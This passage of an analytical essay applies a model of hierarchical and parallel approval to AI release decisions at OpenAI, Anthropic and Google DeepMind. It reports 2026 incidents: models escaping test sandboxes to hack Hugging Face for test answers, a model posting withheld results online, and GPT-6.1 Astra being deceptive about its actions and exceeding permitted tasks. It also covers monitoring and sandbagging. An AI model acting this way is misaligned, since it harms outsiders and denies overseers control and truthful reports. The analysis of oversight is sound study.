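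A single project's effect on the race with China is unclear. Combining the West's computing power could speed up the project and lengthen its lead, which would give it more time to pause later. But bureaucracy, reduced innovation, and Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan could slow it down. Forethought adds that pausing might be politically harder even with a longer lead. If a government has justified the merger by the need to beat China, its officials will struggle to explain why the project should stop just before it succeeds. In the model, this would lower every reviewer's threshold at once.

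Other countries may also refuse to let one project win. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if a state tried aggressively to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The threat of sabotage would act as an outside veto on the project, but it would be a poor safety review. If a model gave its owner dominance, rivals would have as much reason to sabotage it if it were safe as if it were unsafe.

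Theft could undo a merger's protection, because a thief could use the model without the project's approval. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, since it would probably have more resources for security and fewer systems to defend, though it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought concludes that centralization is more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China.

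Delays from reviews also cause losses. Sah observes that coordination almost always causes delay, and that delay probably does more harm when conditions change quickly. Without rivals, high stakes would justify a long wait. If a delay loses 5% of the gain from a safe model, and an unsafe release loses 100 times the full gain, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an unsafe release by more than 0.05 percentage points.

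A project has more to lose by waiting when it has foreign competitors. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a plan for an agreement between the United States and China, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months. If reviews delayed each generation of models by four months, the first delay would halve such a lead, unless China delayed its own models too. A project that expected this would have a reason to skip layers of review, including those that made it safer than the developers it replaced.

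### Several developers under shared rules

Forethought's best guess is that centralizing Western AGI development is probably bad overall, though it is very uncertain. Its main objection is that concentrating power could leave fewer people with influence over the future and help a small group seize permanent control. This danger exists even if every AI system does what its developers intend, so a lower rate of false approval would not remove it. Centralization also bears on decision errors, because a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose its mistakes.

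Forethought thinks that how well an arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. One of its suggestions is a central project that only trains models and tests their safety, then shares access with private companies that adapt the models and sell services based on them. Another is to keep several developers but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable model.

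The second suggestion adds a shared layer to every developer's hierarchy. The central body might act as an independent reviewer that approves 80% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, giving a single verdict on each kind of model. If so, the five developers in the example would together approve 78% of safe models and 3.8% of unsafe ones, compared with 51% and 2.7% for one project with three layers. A common veto would therefore prevent most of the five developers' false approvals while still letting one developer approve a safe model that another had wrongly rejected. As with any added layer, the body would help much less if it relied on the developers' own tests.

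AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, part of a scenario called AI 2040, combines many developers with international restrictions. *Plan A* recommends that the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) and to delay its development until 2040. In the scenario, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and all AI research becomes public. AI Futures Project fears that if the race continues, people will lose control of AI, or a tiny group will control the only superintelligent systems for some months.

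Such a plan increases the number of developers without letting each one approve whatever it likes. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which both countries regulate frontier AI, so neither has to fear the other is cutting corners. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, frontier training centres would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Outsiders could then find faults that a developer's own reviewers had missed. But if every developer adopted the same published methods, their models might share faults that nobody had found.

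The scenario illustrates how the countries would settle a disagreement. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress towards a model that keeps learning after release, which could invalidate earlier safety tests. Chinese regulators consider the research acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both sides. More generally, the countries ban practices that a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe. This resembles a committee vote, except that nobody has set how much each country's vote counts or how many votes a ban needs.

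*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan therefore has no real decision procedure. The plan deters cheating by letting countries destroy much of a rival's computing power, and the article doubts that countries would agree to this without first having rules for resolving disputes. It also sees little reason to expect bargaining power to lead to wise decisions. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation.

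Another criticism, from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that if the agreement collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if the countries had never made it. This matters less to people who think catastrophe is almost certain without a deal, but if the risk would otherwise have been about 10%, a failed agreement could make things much worse. The plan's answer is to destroy the computing power built since the agreement if either side abandons it.

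## How AI developers have approved and withheld models

At a leading AI developer, an advisory group, senior executives and a board may all review a model before its release. They form a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense only if each of the three can stop the release. A group that can only advise may improve the decision, but it doesn't add a required approval. Each layer's value also depends on whether it gathers its own evidence or relies on what the layer below reports.

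### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's procedure for models that might contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI's staff test it and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The panel judges whether the model has reached one of two levels of dangerous capability. At the "High" level, a model makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping novices create known biological weapons, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, a model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development.

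The advisory group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards, but it cannot block a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the final decision on what the group recommends. If the chief executive always follows a negative recommendation, the group's approval is in effect required, but the chief executive can stop following such recommendations at any time.

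The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them, but a release doesn't have to wait for the board's consent. Suppose the chief executive and the board would each approve 30% of unsafe models and err independently. If the board had to approve every release, 9% of unsafe models would pass. If it examined only one decision in four and let the others stand, about 25% would pass.

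Much of the committee's evidence comes from the people it oversees. When OpenAI turned the committee into an independent oversight body, it arranged for company leaders to brief members on safety evaluations of major models. The committee can demand further reports, but it has to know what to ask for. NASA's senior officials had a similar problem before Challenger's last launch, when they received the contractor's recommendation to go ahead but were not told that its engineers had objected.

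All these reviewers also depend on the same tests. OpenAI acknowledges that a model might do worse in a safety test than in real use, which it calls sandbagging. If the tests missed sandbagging, the staff, the advisory group, the chief executive and the board could all make the same mistake. The advisory group can reduce this risk by asking for deeper tests or an outside opinion.

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety engineers would have a say much earlier in model development and launches. Early involvement helps them spot problems, but reviewers who work closely with developers may adopt the developers' assumptions, as NASA's safety engineers may have adopted those of contractors before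 1986.

### Approvals at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, the original version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. If these companies copied one another's tests and definitions, they may all miss the same risks.

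Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, relies on published Risk Reports, and outside experts review some of them. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly. The trust can use the reviews to get evidence not prepared by management, but these powers don't include a veto over releases.

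Google DeepMind's approval requirement is clearer. Under a procedure it announced in February 2025, its staff write a "safety case" for a model that has reached a critical level of a capability people could misuse, arguing that the company has reduced the model's severe risks to an acceptable level (Google DeepMind, 2025). A corporate governance body then reviews the safety case. According to ConductAtlas, which summarizes company policies, the company needs this body's approval before making the model generally available.

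However, the governance body is part of the company, and it relies mainly on a case written by the company's own staff. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several changes in the April 2026 version, including stronger protection against theft by insiders. But it calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

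| Body | Can it stop a release? | Main source of its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, it recommends | Reports by OpenAI's staff, plus any further tests or outside opinions it requests |
| OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Yes | The advisory group's recommendation |
| OpenAI's board | Yes, by reversing a decision | Briefings from management and any reports the board demands |
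| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not through its powers of review | Risk Reports, briefings and outside reviews |
| Google DeepMind's governance body | Yes, by rejecting a safety case | A safety case by the company's staff |

### Harm before any release decision

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models cheated by escaping from their isolated environment and breaking into Hugging Face, which held the answers to the test. They included versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack.

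OpenAI also disclosed in July that it had pulled back another unreleased model over safety concerns. The company had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly.

In both incidents, the false approval was the decision to run the models in environments they could escape from. A review before public release could not have prevented either one. The decision affected outsiders as much as some releases do, which is why Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the attack to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

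A release approval may not apply to the version of a model that causes harm. Researchers often test a model without the safeguards that its public version has, to learn everything it can do. OpenAI might therefore be right to approve the public version of a model but wrong to let a version without safeguards run in a poorly isolated test.

The developers' rules covered internal work unevenly. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, but it also required some protection before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states how the company complies with AI laws, covers internal use only in some cases. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments, but only for models with advanced abilities in AI research.

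Separate developers also made the same kind of mistake. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Both companies trusted test environments that failed to contain their models, so having two developers exposed the public to a similar error twice. Two companies that judged the danger independently might have taken different precautions.

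By November OpenAI had added approvals at earlier points. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, so the reviews form a hierarchy. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in the reviews, and the board committee oversees them.

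The first of these reviews comes after training has begun, so it can't make the research stage safe. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring for that. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment to check that the barriers hold.

### Monitoring as a veto

A reviewer can approve a training run before it starts, but can't foresee everything a model will do over the following weeks. OpenAI therefore uses automated monitors that look for attempts to escape, steal data or get around safeguards. Monitoring works like a veto rule. The training run continues unless a monitor or a person stops it, so it will continue if a problem goes undetected.

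OpenAI has partly reversed this default, so that a run needs a positive judgment to continue after a serious alert. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and some pauses will interrupt harmless work.

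OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack to see whether the expanded system would have caught it. In the replay, the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even if investigating the alert had taken another half hour, OpenAI would have had more than a day to stop them.

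The replay result is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real incident because OpenAI had designed the system after studying the attack. An unplanned incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The monitors worked, but the approval process had failed again, because someone had let the run start with a gap in its isolation.

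AI monitors may also make the same mistakes as the models they watch, as the models in Li and Hai's tests did with each other. A monitor that resembles the model in training might therefore overlook the behaviour that OpenAI's researchers also failed to foresee. OpenAI also notes that monitoring is harder if a model leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning.

### One Astra released and another withheld

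OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development of models with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. These abilities included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was preparing for release, though it stressed that the assessment was preliminary. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. Other work on the model continued. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents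 hacked startup*, Glaese told reporters that researchers would have to wait until the new requirements were met, however long that took.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. It classified the model as its first at the Critical cyber level in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post. Two days later, it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions on its most dangerous cyber abilities. The release came about four weeks after the first warning.

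Stronger safeguards may have made this release safe, but the rule could block Astra only until OpenAI decided that its new safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI stood to gain from the release, and it had also written the standard and judged whether the model met it. A required approval gives less protection when the people who want to proceed can revise its terms.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was days or weeks from its planned release, according to *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, Reporter.gr's Greek account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI therefore rejected the model at the last stage, after it had paid for most of the work.

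*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found two problems with the model. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe.

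OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), and these faults were partly a side effect. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up too easily. A reviewer who looked only at how many tasks were finished would have considered the model an improvement.

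It is less clear who refused the release than why. Jain explained the decision publicly, while press accounts attribute it to the company. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have made the decision. The advisory group may have recommended against the model and persuaded that person, or that person may have reached the same conclusion independently. The advisory group would have made a difference only if it persuaded them.

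Jain also said that OpenAI sets an especially high standard for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A stricter standard for release makes sense if a public model can harm more people. But the July attack shows that an internal model can harm outsiders too, so a model that fails the release standard may still be dangerous to use inside the company.

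The refusal may not be final, because OpenAI can train later models from the same base. That would amount to a resubmission, which is safe only if the new training removes the deception and unauthorized actions rather than teaching a later model to hide them in tests.

### How rivals affect the decision to wait

Some developers' policies explicitly take competitors into account. Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer contained its unconditional promise to pause. *Semafor* reported at the time that Anthropic would not pause, even without adequate safeguards, if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The current version, in effect since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

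The reasoning is that a pause does little good if a less careful rival immediately takes over the lead. But if two developers are level and both follow this rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither would pause, even if both believed their next models were unsafe. They would need an agreement, or someone with authority over both, to stop together.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a related exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI therefore cannot match the least careful developer, but that developer's false approval can still lower OpenAI's threshold.

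Competition has not prevented every pause. OpenAI stopped or restricted frontier training in August and September 2026 despite significant costs and delays to its research. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. These decisions suggest that developers do not always release whatever they can.

Outside pressure may explain part of it. The August and September pauses followed incidents that OpenAI had to contain, and the company faced close scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also just called for slower development. A developer may lose less by withholding a model when the public is watching and its main rival has promised restraint too.

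A direct test of the polyarchy's main danger would need a model that one developer withheld as unsafe and a rival then released. GPT-6.1 Astra is a poor candidate because OpenAI withheld it for its behaviour. A rival could build an equally capable model that reported its actions honestly, and releasing that model would not mean accepting what OpenAI had rejected.

A dangerous ability would make a better test. If one developer restricted a model because it could attack well-defended computer systems, and another released a model with the same ability to everyone, the release would defeat much of the purpose of the restriction. To show that this had happened, researchers would have to compare what the public versions could do, since a model that refuses dangerous requests is not equivalent to one that fulfils them. They would also need to know how many people had access to each model. Even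 if the two models matched closely, researchers could conclude only that the developers had disagreed. It might take years to find out whether the first had made a false rejection or the second a false approval.

### Outside tests, promises and laws

Outside testers can correct a developer's mistakes if they have evidence of their own. Before deploying Astra, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to evaluate the model's cyber abilities. But under its framework, OpenAI treats outside results as evidence for its own decision, so an agency cannot stop a release by reporting that the model is unsafe.

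Tests of GPT-6 Astra show why a reviewer needs more than the developer's summary. OpenAI's documentation described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting restrictions, according to Origo. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, *The Next Web* reported in September. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

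In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to admit them. Such evaluators could see internal models and test results that a company might not send to an agency, and they could examine a training environment before a model escapes from it. However, they would add a required approval only if the company also agreed to wait for their consent.

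The White House accord of 29 September has a similar limit. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own rules might also find nothing wrong with an unsafe release. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the chief executive overrule the advisory group, so a release that the group opposed could still comply with the framework.

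Some laws impose binding duties but leave most of the decision to the developer. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It counts a risk as systemic if, for instance, a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI itself assesses the remaining risk and decides whether it is acceptable.

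Government consent before release would add a real layer of approval. Yeniçağ reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after obtaining official approval, but that approval was a requirement only if OpenAI would have had to withhold the model after a refusal. The approval process evidently did not prevent researchers from using unrestricted versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test that led to the July attack.

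Regulators can also act after a developer has approved a model. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*. An investigation cannot undo an approval that has already caused harm, but it may make developers stricter about future approvals if they expect to bear more of the harm they cause to others.

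### Cases that leave no record

Most of the 2026 cases come from OpenAI, which also supplied most of the explanations and had an interest in presenting a delay as responsible. Rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra had an obvious commercial cost, which makes the stated reason more believable, but a company might also withhold a model because it is too expensive to run or too similar to one already on sale. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need the test results, the advisory group's recommendation and the reasons for the final decision.

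Developers also have little reason to publicize a model they abandon. OpenAI had to explain its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra because the release was close. If another company had dropped a similar model earlier, the public might never have heard of it. Known cases therefore probably understate how often developers reject models.

False rejections are the hardest to find. Users might have benefited from GPT-6.1 Astra's greater abilities and managed its faults without serious harm, but they will never use that version. No developer has released a sample of its rejected models to find out how many were safe, and doing so would defeat the purpose of rejecting them.

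A record of harmless releases is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Twenty releases without a catastrophe would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to 14% per release. The estimate is even less reliable if later models are more dangerous than those already released.
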